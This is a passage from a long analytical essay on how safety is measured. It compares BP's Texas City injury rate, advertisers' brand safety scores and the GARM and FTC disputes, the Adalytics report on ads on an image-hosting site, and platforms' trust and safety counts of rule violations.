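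Liability management explains only part of this. BP did save money at the expense of safety in 2002, when it chose a cheaper option over its engineers' proposal to connect the stack to a flare. But the explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, so relying on the injury rate left BP as badly informed about its own financial risk as about the danger to its workers.

### The case for procedures

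Texas City is also a strong argument for procedures, because BP had neglected so many of them. Mark Kaszniak, an investigator quoted in a statement by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), said the accident probably would not have happened if the refinery had thoroughly followed the federal process safety rule. The rule required a study of the tower's pressure relief system, and that study was 13 years overdue.

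A written requirement lets inspectors check what a company does. An inspector can prove that a required study is missing more easily than that the company cares too little about safety. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations of its rules, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. The rule had given OSHA something to enforce, but OSHA had not enforced it in time.

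Procedures also preserve knowledge when people leave. The tower's gauge misread the liquid level partly because its settings came from data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975. Up-to-date records would have given staff the right settings despite turnover among engineers and managers.

Even so, Kaszniak called procedures the "least reliable safeguard" against process accidents, because they depend on people doing the right thing at the right moment. An automatic control could have stopped the flow into the tower. The CPSC likewise treats warnings as a last resort.

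Procedures work better when somebody checks their results. BP had minimum requirements for its most hazardous equipment, and each refinery compared its practice with them and planned how to close the gaps. The panel's consultants checked a sample to confirm that the refineries had closed the gaps or were closing them, and called the programme excellent. Regulators also need evidence that procedures work. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session that the Australian workplace regulator Comcare held with Rae and Provan, asked what evidence regulators rely on when they try to protect frontline workers by regulating management systems.

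### Signs that an indicator has failed

The clearest sign is that an indicator improves while independent measures of harm, or of the events that lead to it, get worse. While Texas City's injury rate was reaching its best level, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. That rise alone is not conclusive, because staff may have reported more leaks. But the refinery's equipment was also available less of the time, which better reporting would not explain.

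A second warning sign is that performance changes when the bonus does. Until 2003, completing process safety tasks on schedule counted towards bonuses at Texas City. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, which the manager responsible attributed to the change in the bonus formula. A high completion rate proves little by itself, since the refinery's maintenance software let staff close a repair order without doing the repair. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board relies on a completion count too. Twenty years after the explosion, it reported that all but one of its 26 recommendations had been successfully closed. It also says that they brought important improvements in process safety, but that claim needs separate evidence.

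Incident counts can also be too low to believe. From 2000 to 2002, BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, had ten major incidents but reported no "high potential" incidents, meaning ones that could easily have been major. The Carson refinery in California recorded 36 near misses for every major incident, while Cherry Point in Washington recorded 1,770. The Baker panel thought this difference was unlikely to be real. Fear may explain some of the missing reports, since Texas City's own safety plan said that the site was not reporting every incident because staff feared the consequences. Where staff are afraid to report, a fall in reported incidents may mean that the danger is growing.

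The most direct test is to compare the records with what they describe. Cherry Point's figures showed almost no overdue equipment inspections, but the panel's consultants went to the refinery and found that several vessels and many sections of piping were overdue for inspection. Outsiders can check a refinery's records by examining the pipes. It is harder for them to check an advertiser's brand safety score, a platform's estimate of how often users see rule-breaking content, or the test results an AI company publishes with a model, because the company or its contractor usually holds the underlying data.

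## How advertisers define and score brand safety

A brand safety score rates the pages and videos on which a company's ads appear. Advertisers pay for one because they rarely choose those pages and videos themselves. When someone opens a web page, software typically auctions the ad space in a fraction of a second, and other software bids for advertisers, largely according to what it can infer about the reader. On YouTube and Facebook, the platform's own algorithms match ads to viewers. A company that buys a million views by young parents may have its ads shown on thousands of pages that none of its staff has seen.

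The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) represents large companies that buy advertising. Its *Brand safety and suitability* (2022) compares an ad buyer, who doesn't know in advance where an ad will appear, to a shopper who has to eat whatever is in an unmarked tin. Buyers can't always find out afterwards either. PPC Land's *MRC restricts property level ad verification from brand safety claims* reports that if an ad sits inside several nested frames, browser security features can hide the surrounding page from the software that checks it. A Fortune 500 marketer quoted in Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology* wanted every buying platform to show advertisers the full address of each page.

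Companies worry about these placements because consumers may take an ad as an endorsement of whatever is next to it. How much the placements hurt brands is less clear. *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), a guide from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an online advertising trade body, cites a survey in which 62% of respondents said they would stop using a brand whose ads appeared beside low-quality content. But the survey came from Integral Ad Science, which sells brand safety services, and people don't always do what they tell surveys. *Brands in Unsafe Places*, which draws on Twitter data and six experiments, is better evidence. It links such placements to a loss of trust in the brand, though it also cites an earlier study that found no effect.

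### The YouTube boycott and the common floor

In 2017 Alexi Mostrous of *The Times* of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on websites and YouTube videos linked to terrorist groups. Procter & Gamble (P&G), PepsiCo and others stopped advertising on YouTube, and P&G stayed away for a year. YouTube made it harder for channels to earn a share of ad revenue. It also began automatically checking whether each video eligible for ads was safe for brands, and let advertisers choose among three tiers of videos.

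The advertising agencies then tried to agree on what every brand should avoid. In September 2018 the 4A's (2018), the American agencies' trade association, published a "Brand Safety Floor" of 13 content categories for which an advertiser might adopt a "never appropriate" rule. The same day it released a "Brand Suitability Framework", which assigned risk levels to content within those categories, because advertisers disagree about what is risky.

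In 2019 a gunman used Facebook to livestream an attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025) describes how New Zealand advertisers boycotted the platform and persuaded the WFA to call on brands everywhere to hold social media companies to account. That year the WFA launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought together large advertisers, their agencies and platforms including YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

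GARM built on the 4A's work and consulted non-governmental organisations. In September 2020 it published definitions for 11 categories of content:

- adult content
- arms
- crime and human rights violations
- death, injury and military conflict
- online piracy
- hate speech
- obscenity
- drugs, tobacco and alcohol
- spam and malware
- terrorism
- debated social issues

It added misinformation in 2022. In each category, GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* sets a floor, below which no ad should appear, and three levels of risk above it. The levels for terrorism work like this:

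| Level | Examples | Who would advertise there |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Promotion of graphic terrorist activity | Nobody |
| High risk | Disturbing depictions of attacks | Only advertisers that accept high risk |
| Medium risk | Films and dramas about terrorism, breaking news | Advertisers that accept medium or high risk |
| Low risk | Educational material, news features | Advertisers that accept any risk |

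Content below the floor ranges from child abuse images and human trafficking, which involve terrible harm, to excessive swearing, which mostly offends people. Advertisers might not want to be seen next to any of it. The categories cover only what surrounds an ad, so they leave out the scam ads that Meta's staff estimated at billions of dollars a year, in which the ad itself does the harm.

### From a page to a percentage

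Measurement firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science turn these definitions into a score. Their software first sorts pages into categories, usually by reading the URL and the text. The advertiser can then choose which risk levels to accept, list sites to include or exclude, and add its own forbidden words.

Before the auction, a filter uses these settings to stop the advertiser's software from bidding on unsuitable pages. If such a page gets through and the advertiser wins the auction, the measuring firm may still be able to block the ad before it appears. If the firm is only monitoring, the ad runs and the firm records an "incident". At the end of the campaign, the firm reports the number of blocks and incidents, and the percentage of ads that ran in acceptable places.

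A keyword list is the crudest of these tools. If a forbidden word appears in a page's address or text, the advertiser doesn't buy the space. A list containing "shot" would exclude both a murder report and a football match report. Chris Vargo, who runs a company that classifies web pages, told AdExchanger in *Brands Aim To Get Smarter About Brand Safety* that even the best technology could not reliably separate reporting on a subject from promoting it. Keyword lists have also cost news publishers revenue.

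An IAB case study shows that advertisers judge brand safety settings by commercial results. In February 2020, as coronavirus dominated the Italian news, Vodafone Italia's settings began blocking its ads at three times the previous rate. The company changed its keyword settings to distinguish negative coverage from neutral or positive coverage, and exempted some home pages. Daily blocks fell by 49%. The IAB judged the change by the campaign's wider reach, higher sales and lower cost per customer.

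The accuracy of a score depends largely on whether the firm rates a whole site or each page. Under site-level rating, which the industry calls property-level, an unclassified page takes the rating of its site. That may be good enough for a recipe site whose editors approve everything, but it works badly where any user can upload a picture, especially if the software reads only text. Content-level rating covers the text, images, video and audio of each page, so it is more expensive and much harder.

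Advertisers rely on the Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body, to audit the measuring firms, which submit their services voluntarily. Its 2012 standard covers site-level checks of keywords and text, and its 2018 standard for content-level checks added requirements for images, video and audio. In October 2025 Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues at the MRC acknowledged in *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* that firms often sold site-level checks as "brand safety", although the 2012 standard never used the word "safety". Few firms had submitted content-level services for audit, and fewer had won accreditation. The MRC gave firms six months to stop using "brand safety" for site-level checks. They may still call those checks "suitability" if they disclose the limits.

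That deadline fell on April 18, 2026. Five days earlier, the Media Rating Council (MRC, 2026) renewed its accreditation of DoubleVerify's site-level service, and the approved statistics still included "Brand Safe Ads". In June, the MRC renewed Integral Ad Science's accreditation for other measurements but excluded ad verification. The MRC gave no reason in its summary (Media Rating Council, 2026).

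Content-level accreditation remains rarer. Google has it for its own controls on YouTube, so the company selling the ads also rates the videos they run beside. In January 2026, Zefr, an independent firm, gained it for certain English-language YouTube videos, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Accreditation Status Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026).

### What the percentage leaves out

Suppose a firm measures 900,000 ads for a company, and 2,000 of them ran beside explicit images on a photo-sharing site. The firm checks text at site level and has rated the whole site safe. It therefore records no incidents:

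900,000 ÷ 900,000 = 100% safe.

A firm that examined the images would have found 898,000 acceptable placements:

898,000 ÷ 900,000 = 99.78% safe.

The difference is only 0.22 percentage points, and a report that rounded to the nearest whole number would show 100% either way. The more accurate figure would still help the advertiser, which could stop buying space on the site. But the score would fall by the same amount whether the pictures were legal pornography made by consenting adults or intimate photographs stolen from one woman and posted without her consent.

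The score also doesn't show how much the company spent on bad placements or who received the money. If the ads cost $5 per thousand, the company spent $4,500, including $10 on the 2,000 bad placements. The site received part of that $10, and the companies that handled the sale received the rest. The measuring firm may also have earned a fee on those ads. In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), she and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the MRC whether its guidelines let accredited firms keep their fees for measuring ads on illegal sites. They wrote after reports that ads from advertisers using accredited firms had appeared on a site known to host child sexual abuse material.

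The company can raise its score to a genuine 100% by refusing to buy space on the photo-sharing site. This is a gain, because its money no longer reaches the site's owner. But the woman's photographs are still there, and another advertiser may buy the space the next month. If enough advertisers left, the site might remove the pictures or close, but one company's score would not measure that either.

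Large platforms publish similar percentages. In 2024 Google described YouTube as "99% brand safe" by GARM's floor, with an error rate below 1%. An error rate of 0.9% would still put 9 million of every billion ads beside content that the industry thinks no advertiser should support.

Trends in these numbers are also hard to interpret. PPC Land reported that 4.6% of placements in North America broke brand suitability settings in 2024, down 15% from the previous year, and said it was unclear whether the places where ads ran had become safer or the measurement had changed. Each advertiser decides what counts as unsuitable, so the rate could also have fallen because advertisers loosened their settings, even if the content stayed the same. BP's injury rate had the same problem, although it did count people who had been hurt.

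### How advertisers shape platform rules

Brand safety affects what the public sees, even though the score doesn't measure harm to the public. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues in *From brand safety to suitability* (2023) that advertisers influence platforms in four ways.

Advertisers influence platforms most directly through the rules on what users may post. Meta told advertisers that Facebook's content rules matched or exceeded GARM's floor everywhere, so Facebook in principle banned anything that the industry considered unsafe for every brand. According to research that Griffin reviews, advertisers also contributed a good deal to platforms' strict bans on sexual content.

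Platforms can also demonetise content, meaning they leave it up but stop running ads on it. Creators who share the ad revenue then lose income and have a reason to avoid the subject. YouTube's policy, as Griffin describes it, ruled out ads on discussions of terrorism and of sensitive current events such as war, even for advertisers willing to accept high risk. GARM's framework rated breaking news on these subjects as only medium risk.

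Advertisers' own settings are a third kind of influence. YouTube, Meta and TikTok each offer three tiers and usually place advertisers in the middle one unless they choose another. If most advertisers keep this default, content outside the middle tier earns little, even though no rule forbids ads on it. Griffin expects this to discourage creators much as demonetisation does.

Finally, platforms may promote content that suits advertisers through their recommendations and product design, though this claim has the least evidence. YouTube has denied that demonetisation affects recommendations, while YouTube creator Jörg Sprave found a close correlation between the two in his own case. Griffin says that conclusive evidence is lacking and argues mainly from incentives, since a platform funded by ads benefits when people watch videos that can carry them.

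The industry's change of vocabulary from "safety" to "suitability" could in theory reduce this influence, because content that some brands refuse can still earn money from others. The IAB uses "safety" for avoiding content that is wrong for any advertiser, and "suitability" for fitting placements to one brand's values. For example, an article about strong drinks that get people drunk quickly could be acceptable for one company and unsuitable for another.

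Griffin argues that in practice the tools have made platforms more alike. Meta and TikTok both hired Zefr to sort content, and Zefr based its categories on GARM's. GARM's framework rated partisan discussion of debated social issues, which includes a lot of ordinary political argument, as high risk, and the default settings excluded it. Griffin also thinks that replacing "safety" with "suitability" shifts the focus from particular dangers and encourages platforms to favour whatever helps brands sell. In 2022, for instance, TikTok announced that it would recommend influencers' videos more if the influencers took part in brand campaigns.

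Griffin's article examines published policies, so it can show that the tools resemble one another but not how many advertisers keep the default settings. It also cannot show how much any platform's rules would have differed without advertisers. Platforms also ban hateful or explicit content because it drives users away and governments object to it.

### A public purpose

Brand safety seems to be mostly liability management, judging by whose losses count, what triggers action and when the work is finished. GroupM's *Brand Safety* (2019), a guide from one of the world's largest ad-buying companies, defines the term as any risk an advertiser may face in the digital supply chain, and divides the risks into financial, reputational and legal ones. Advertisers left YouTube in 2017 after a newspaper printed their names, although the extremist videos were already on the site. An advertiser's problem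 is solved once its ads run somewhere else.

The Christchurch boycott fits this pattern less well. New Zealand's advertisers were reacting to a massacre and to Facebook's failure to stop its broadcast, and they demanded that the platform change. Their reputations were also at stake, but that alone probably doesn't explain the boycott.

The MRC's 2012 standard dealt with whether a campaign ran as ordered, for example in the right country and away from competitors' ads. When the industry later took up the word "safety", it meant the safety of brands, so "drift" is the wrong description of brand safety. If the meaning moved at all, it moved towards the public, though the scores still measured where ads ran. GARM's framework aimed to reduce the availability of harmful content online and mentioned public safety, language that is absent from GroupM's definition. The British government, which advertises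 on behalf of the public, went further. Government Communications' *SAFER framework for digital brand safety* lists freedom of speech and ethics among its five principles.

Campaigners tried to use advertisers' fear of bad publicity to win changes at Facebook. In June 2020, a month after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a coalition that included the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change launched Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July. Its nine demands included more accountability and support for people who had suffered hate and harassment, which no brand safety score measured. At the campaign's height, 1,100 advertisers took part.

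In terms of Shavell's model, the campaigners were trying to raise Facebook's expected cost in a way that Section 230 did not block, because the law could not make Coca-Cola keep buying ads. But the threat was small. Facebook had millions of advertisers, and in 2019 it said that the largest 100 brought in less than 20% of its revenue. Hill recounts that revenue did not dip during the boycott and that some participants kept using other advertising tools linked to Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook would not change its policies because of a threat to a small percentage of its revenue.

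Facebook nevertheless created a senior civil rights post, banned Holocaust denial, added warning labels to some posts and removed groups belonging to the extremist Boogaloo movement. Hill credits the boycott with adding to criticism that was already pushing Facebook toward such changes, so it's unclear how many would have happened without it. The boycott barely affected sales, so publicity and pressure from civil rights groups seem likelier causes than lost revenue. Some of the measures probably protected people, whatever Facebook's reasons for adopting them.

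Facebook also resisted the campaign's demands partly by pointing to its membership of GARM and its work with advertisers there. GARM's floor ruled out ads beside content that incites racial hatred, and the major platforms soon agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with it. But the floor was a standard for where ads should run, and it committed Facebook to little of what the campaigners wanted for the targets of abuse.

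In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Hill suggests that campaigners accepted companies' definitions of safety because they had few other ways to put pressure on platforms. That made their influence depend on advertisers' willingness to act together. GARM suspended its work in August 2024, after Elon Musk's company X sued it over this cooperation.

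## What brand safety missed, what it blocked, and how it became a legal risk

A brand safety vendor can approve a page that no advertiser would knowingly pay for, or reject a page that harms nobody. Researchers and politicians have complained about both mistakes. Companies adopted brand safety to reduce their risk, but it has also added to that risk, because since 2024 advertisers and their agencies have had to defend the idea of common rules in court.

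### Ads on an image-sharing site

The best-documented case of a missed harm is in *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website*, which the research firm Adalytics published in February 2025. Adalytics also sells ad-tech services, so it may gain when advertisers lose confidence in other vendors.

Its researchers found the case by accident. In late 2024 they were studying how often ad companies showed US government ads to bots instead of people. They searched the archive of URLScan.io, a service whose bot visits web pages and saves screenshots, including any ads that load. One page from November 2024 appeared to show an explicit image of a girl aged between four and six, and ads had loaded while the bot was saving it. The researchers closed the page and reported it to law enforcement and child protection bodies in the United States and Canada. According to Marketing Brew's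 *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection received several reports from the firm and issued takedown notices for two that it judged to be child sexual abuse material.

The page was on ibb.co, which belongs to the image-hosting site imgbb.com. Anyone can upload a picture there without registering, hide it from search engines and set it to delete itself. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of online child abuse, notifies companies when it confirms that they are hosting such material. It publishes the yearly totals for each company, and it sent imgbb 2 notices in 2021, 5 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. These totals are a poor measure of how much abuse material a site hosts, because they depend on what people find and report, but a vendor could have looked them up.

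Adalytics then went through thousands of archived pages from the two addresses. It found ads for Mastercard, Starbucks, PepsiCo and dozens of other large advertisers on pages with explicit images. An ad for the Department of Homeland Security's campaign against human trafficking ran beside pornography, and Save the Children had ads on the site. The researchers published no examples involving children, so their public evidence covers only adult material. Several advertisers, whom Adalytics did not name, said their vendors had scored 100% of their measured ads on the site as safe or suitable, but the archive showed that some of those advertisers' ads had run beside sexual images.

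The evidence does not show how often this happened. Code from DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science (IAS) in an ad may mean only that the firm was counting views, and a client may have ignored a warning or chosen loose settings. Adalytics acknowledged these limits. It also noted that many advertisers' buying software showed only that their ads had run somewhere on ibb.co, without page addresses. Those advertisers could not check a score of 100%.

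### The vendors' replies

On the day the findings came out, DoubleVerify responded that ads on imgbb.com made up 0.000047% of the ads it had measured in the previous 30 days, or 470 in every billion. The company also said in its *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) that most of these ads had appeared beside neutral content, that it had blocked tens of thousands of others, and that nothing in the findings explicitly placed its clients' ads beside child abuse material.

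The percentage shows how little the site mattered to DoubleVerify's business. Like the injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery, it would barely change if something terrible happened. DoubleVerify explained that its software classifies a page only after the page has carried a certain number of ads. Until then, ads can run there unless the client has chosen to block unclassified pages, as DoubleVerify said most users of its main pre-auction filter had. Ranking pages by ad traffic makes sense for protecting as many ads as possible, but it works badly for finding abuse, because an image that a few people share through a hidden link may never attract enough ads for its page to be classified.

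The same day, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to DoubleVerify, IAS, Google, Amazon and two industry bodies. In letters published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), they asked DoubleVerify and IAS whether they checked NCMEC's figures each year, how many pages they had reported to NCMEC since 2021, and how much they had earned from measuring ads on sites it had flagged.

The senators also wrote to the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), which certifies advertising companies for brand safety. At least nine TAG-certified vendors had reportedly helped to place ads on imgbb.com. The letter, from Senator Blackburn's office, asked whether TAG thought it acceptable for its members to send money to a site engaged in illegal activity, as long as no ad appeared next to prohibited content. The industry's definition of safety is weak on this point, because an ad beside a harmless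 holiday photograph on imgbb.com would pass a page-level test and still earn the site money.

DoubleVerify changed its practice six days later, one day before the senators' deadline. According to DoubleVerify's *Taking Action* (2025), its staff reviewed three years of NCMEC's public data, covering more than 300 domains and online services. About 100 were already in its categories. The company checked the rest one by one, left out large social media and search platforms that it considered well moderated, and put dozens of sites into a new category called "Highly Illicit: Do Not Monetize". It turned the category on by default and offered it to companies that were not its customers.

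IAS reviewed five years of NCMEC's data, added new sites to a list it applies to every campaign, and began using lists of abuse material from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It already had a category for unmoderated user uploads, but only about 1,100 campaigns used it in 2024. It also said that clients using its suitability product received by default the addresses of pages it labelled unsafe or unsuitable. A client would also need the other addresses to catch a page that IAS had wrongly labelled safe.

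DoubleVerify began giving page-level reports to any brand safety client that asked and planned to widen access later, according to Campaign Asia's *DoubleVerify to add URL-level reporting amid CASM controversy*. Amazon blocked the site and also planned page-level reporting. It told Digiday that it had refunded every advertiser whose ads had appeared there, but would not give the total, according to *Amazon Ads to change URL transparency and reporting after high-profile CSAM report*.

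The order of events looks more like liability management than harm prevention. NCMEC's notices had been public for years, but the vendors didn't go through the list until bad publicity and letters from Congress pushed them to. Even so, the new defaults probably reduce the money that reaches such sites, and they protect advertisers who never open their settings. The effect on imgbb.com may be small, since DoubleVerify said that subscriptions paid for most of it. The refunds went to advertisers. The takedown notices were the action most likely to help the children in the pictures, and they were sent because someone reported what they had seen. In their public statements, the vendors didn't say how many pages they had ever reported.

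Testing the vendors also has legal risks. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over a separate March 2025 report about ads shown to bots, and said its share price had fallen and its staff had spent time rebutting the claims. In 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let DoubleVerify proceed with claims of defamation and false advertising, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. The ruling did not decide whether the bot findings were wrong.

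### Harmless pages that lost their ads

Most estimates of how often brand safety tools block harmless content come from people with a stake in the answer. In 2019 CHEQ, a company that sold an alternative to keyword lists, tested common lists on news sites. It reported that they wrongly flagged more than half of the neutral or positive stories on major sites and nearly three-quarters of the harmless stories on two LGBTQ news sites. Roberto Cavazos, an economist at the University of Baltimore working with CHEQ, estimated that this cost American news publishers about $2.8 billion a year. CHEQ's commercial interest may have inflated these figures, but wrongful blocking is plausible because keyword lists ignore context.

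YouTube creators ran a more direct test that year. They uploaded many short videos with different words in the titles and recorded which ones YouTube's software approved for ads. Some videos with "gay" or "lesbian" in the title lost their ads, then regained them when the creators substituted words such as "happy". YouTube denied having a list of LGBTQ words that caused videos to lose ads. The test covered only the software's first decision, which creators can appeal. But a video often earns much of its money in its first days, so a successful appeal may come too late to recover that income.

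Advertisers have little reason to correct these errors. An ad that runs beside something vile may put the advertiser in the newspapers, but when the software rejects a good article, the advertiser buys space elsewhere, perhaps at a slightly higher price, and the publisher bears most of the loss. In Shavell's terms, the advertiser takes too little care to avoid over-blocking because it bears almost none of the harm. The head of the 4A's acknowledged that harm in 2021, writing to advertisers that narrow buying was "hurting publishers and journalists", according to PPC Land.

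Some of the remedies for missed harm could make over-blocking worse. DoubleVerify's second new category, which is turned on by default, blocks file-sharing sites, though the company acknowledged that they are useful as well as open to abuse. A lawful site in that category now has to persuade advertisers to change a setting that many may not know about.

### Money for misinformation

Advertisers also fund misinformation without intending to. In a 2024 *Nature* study, *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, Ahmad, Sen and colleagues combined data on where companies advertised from 2019 to 2021 with lists of websites that published misinformation. Companies that bought space through automated ad platforms were about ten times as likely to advertise on those sites as companies that did not.

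The researchers then tested whether customers cared. Participants chose among gift cards from different companies. Some then learned that their preferred company's ads had appeared on misinformation sites, and many of them switched. In a separate survey, most business decision-makers did not know that their company's ads ran on such sites, though they strongly preferred to avoid them.

This is a stronger argument for brand safety than the industry's own surveys, because the participants gave up something they wanted. Leaving a misinformation site also serves both the advertiser and the public, at least in principle, because it protects the advertiser's reputation and cuts the site's income. The study did not show that the sites published less as a result. It relied on lists of misinformation sites, partly from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets. Whether agencies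 may use such ratings became the subject of a federal case.

### X's lawsuit and the end of GARM

On August 6, 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large advertisers. It accused them of using GARM, the federation's brand safety alliance, to organise a boycott after Elon Musk bought the platform. A month earlier, staff of the House Judiciary Committee had called GARM's coordination "likely illegal under the antitrust laws". GARM closed three days after the suit. X later added more companies, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell, and said the boycott had cost it billions of dollars.

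In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's antitrust case with prejudice, so X cannot refile the same claims. Antitrust law protects competition, so a company suing under it must show that it lost money because competition was harmed. Boyle held that X had not shown this, even if its revenue had fallen and it had been forced to cut prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* called the advertisers' choices basic business decisions.

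By then GARM had been closed for 19 months. Its members avoided some legal risk by ending it early, though the lawsuit that prompted the closure failed. GARM's standards remained in use, since GroupM told business partners four days after the closure that it would keep following them, according to PPC Land. The lawsuit was about advertising money, and neither the closure nor the dismissal changed what users could post about people targeted by abuse on X.

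### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, had more success. It first acted in September 2025, when it approved Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of IPG, another of the six largest agency groups, on condition that the combined company stop steering ads according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints unless a client told it to. The final version of the condition extended "viewpoints" to cover views about whether news reporting was true, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*.

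On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three more of the six agency groups: Publicis, Dentsu and WPP, which owns GroupM. Their complaint is mainly about competition between agencies. The FTC argued that before 2018, each agency developed its own brand safety tools and competed on price and quality. It argued that the six then agreed on a common floor, first through the 4A's and later through GARM, so advertisers could no longer choose among different standards. In 2023 the six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings.

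The complaint quotes a vice president of the 4A's as saying the agencies "have to put competition aside" on brand safety. It also alleges that GARM's leader proposed widening the definition of misinformation to cover misleading uses of true facts, with the conservative site Breitbart as the example. GARM adopted the change. The FTC alleged that conservative publishers' ad sales then fell sharply. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agreement had damaged both the market and the "marketplace of ideas".

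X's defeat did not settle the FTC's case, because X had complained as a seller of ad space, while the FTC said the victims included the agencies' own clients. A weak point in the FTC's theory is that the floor was only a minimum, so agencies could still compete over how to apply it and over the risk levels above it. The theory is stronger for misinformation, where advertisers disagree about what counts, than for terrorism or child abuse, where a common standard removes a choice that hardly any advertiser wants.

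No court tested either argument. The FTC filed its complaint together with orders that the three agencies had already accepted, and the judge entered them the same day. One commissioner voted for the case and another, Mark Meador, took no part. WPP said it had settled on a "no admit nor deny basis", according to MediaPost's *FTC*. Dentsu told PYMNTS that it was committed to complying with all applicable laws (*Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts*). In June 2026 Havas, the last of the six, accepted a similar order, which the court also approved.

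The three April orders are essentially the same. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) treats common practices as follows:

| Practice | Under the order |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with another agency to limit business with a publisher because of its news or political commentary | Forbidden |
| Choosing where clients' ads run by publishers' politics, by outside journalistic standards or by diversity commitments | Forbidden |
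| Using an exclusion list based on those grounds because a client expressly asked for it | Allowed |
| Offering that client's list to another client | Forbidden |
| Avoiding publishers because their content is fraudulent | Allowed |

The order lasts ten years. For the first five, WPP must pay a monitor and file annual reports with the FTC that include how often each publisher appears on clients' political exclusion lists. The same list can be lawful or unlawful depending on who asked for it, so an agency has a strong reason to get a client's instructions in writing. The client is then responsible for the decision and faces any criticism of it.

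Critics say the government is using economic pressure to punish opinions, which is what it accuses the agencies of doing. An agency bound by the orders cannot decide for itself to use NewsGuard's ratings, because those ratings judge the reliability of news. NewsGuard sued, and a federal appeals court heard its challenge to the Omnicom condition on October 6, 2026. NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, argued that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges pressed him on what harm the company had suffered, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) traces the dispute to anger at Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster,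 over its poor score.

The orders let agencies avoid sites that host child abuse material, and even cooperate against them, because the ban on joint action covers only news and political or social commentary. In its announcement, however, the FTC described the orders more broadly, as preventing agreements on common brand safety standards in general. Cautious lawyers may advise against any joint work, and in February 2026 the 4A's wrote that brand safety was not among its current priorities. A lack of joint work could matter for a site like imgbb.com, where another advertiser can take the space when one leaves.

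On misinformation, the orders mainly help publishers that agencies had excluded for their views, some perhaps unfairly. They do nothing for a reader who gives up a treatment because of a false health story. An agency may still keep ads off the site that published the story if a client asks or if the content is fraudulent, but no longer because the agency itself judges the reporting to be false.

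## How platforms define violations and count them

An advertiser can move its ads away from an abusive post, but only the platform can take the post down. That decision is usually made by a department called trust and safety, which writes the rules for users, enforces them, and publishes figures that outsiders use to judge how safe the platform is.

### From auction fraud to a profession

The name "trust and safety" came from online shopping. eBay opened in 1995 as a site where strangers sent each other money for goods they had never seen, and some sellers kept the money and sent nothing. In 1996 it began letting buyers and sellers rate each other. In January 1999 it announced what it called trust and safety upgrades, including identity checks and free insurance that paid a cheated buyer up to $200. eBay earned a fee on each sale and lost money if people became afraid to trade, so the measures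 that protected its customers also protected its income.

Social networks adopted the name "trust and safety" and applied it to very different problems, such as harassment, terrorist propaganda and encouragement of self-harm. The victims often pay the platform nothing, and some don't use it at all. In 2020, people in the field founded the Trust & Safety Professional Association for those who write and enforce platforms' rules.

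This history fits widening better than drift. The list of harms grew, and the commercial motive was there from the beginning.

### What happens to a post

Platforms publish their rules, and moderators work from longer versions that specify, for example, which insults count as hate speech. Software checks new posts, for example by comparing images with a database of known child abuse material or by estimating how likely a comment is to be bullying. Users also report posts. If the software's estimate is high enough, the platform removes the post automatically. Otherwise it may send the post to a moderator, who checks it against the rules. The platform may delete a post that breaks the rules, show it to fewer people, or suspend its author, who can usually appeal. The company then publishes totals of these actions.

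Platforms' counts of violations leave out harms that no rule describes. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, gave an example in an October 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, which appears in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023). His 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars on Instagram, and someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her badly but came nowhere near breaking a rule, so a moderator would have left it up and it would not have been counted as a violation.

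The gap also covered conduct that would alarm most parents. Meta's rules did not clearly stop adults from flooding a teenager's posts with kiss emojis, according to the campaign group Media Matters. Vulgar sexual messages to children did not necessarily break Instagram's rules either, Ortutay (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress*. Meta replied that since 2021 it had shown "borderline" posts, such as sexually suggestive photographs and near-hate speech, to fewer people even when the posts broke no rule. This helps with posts in a feed but does little about private messages.

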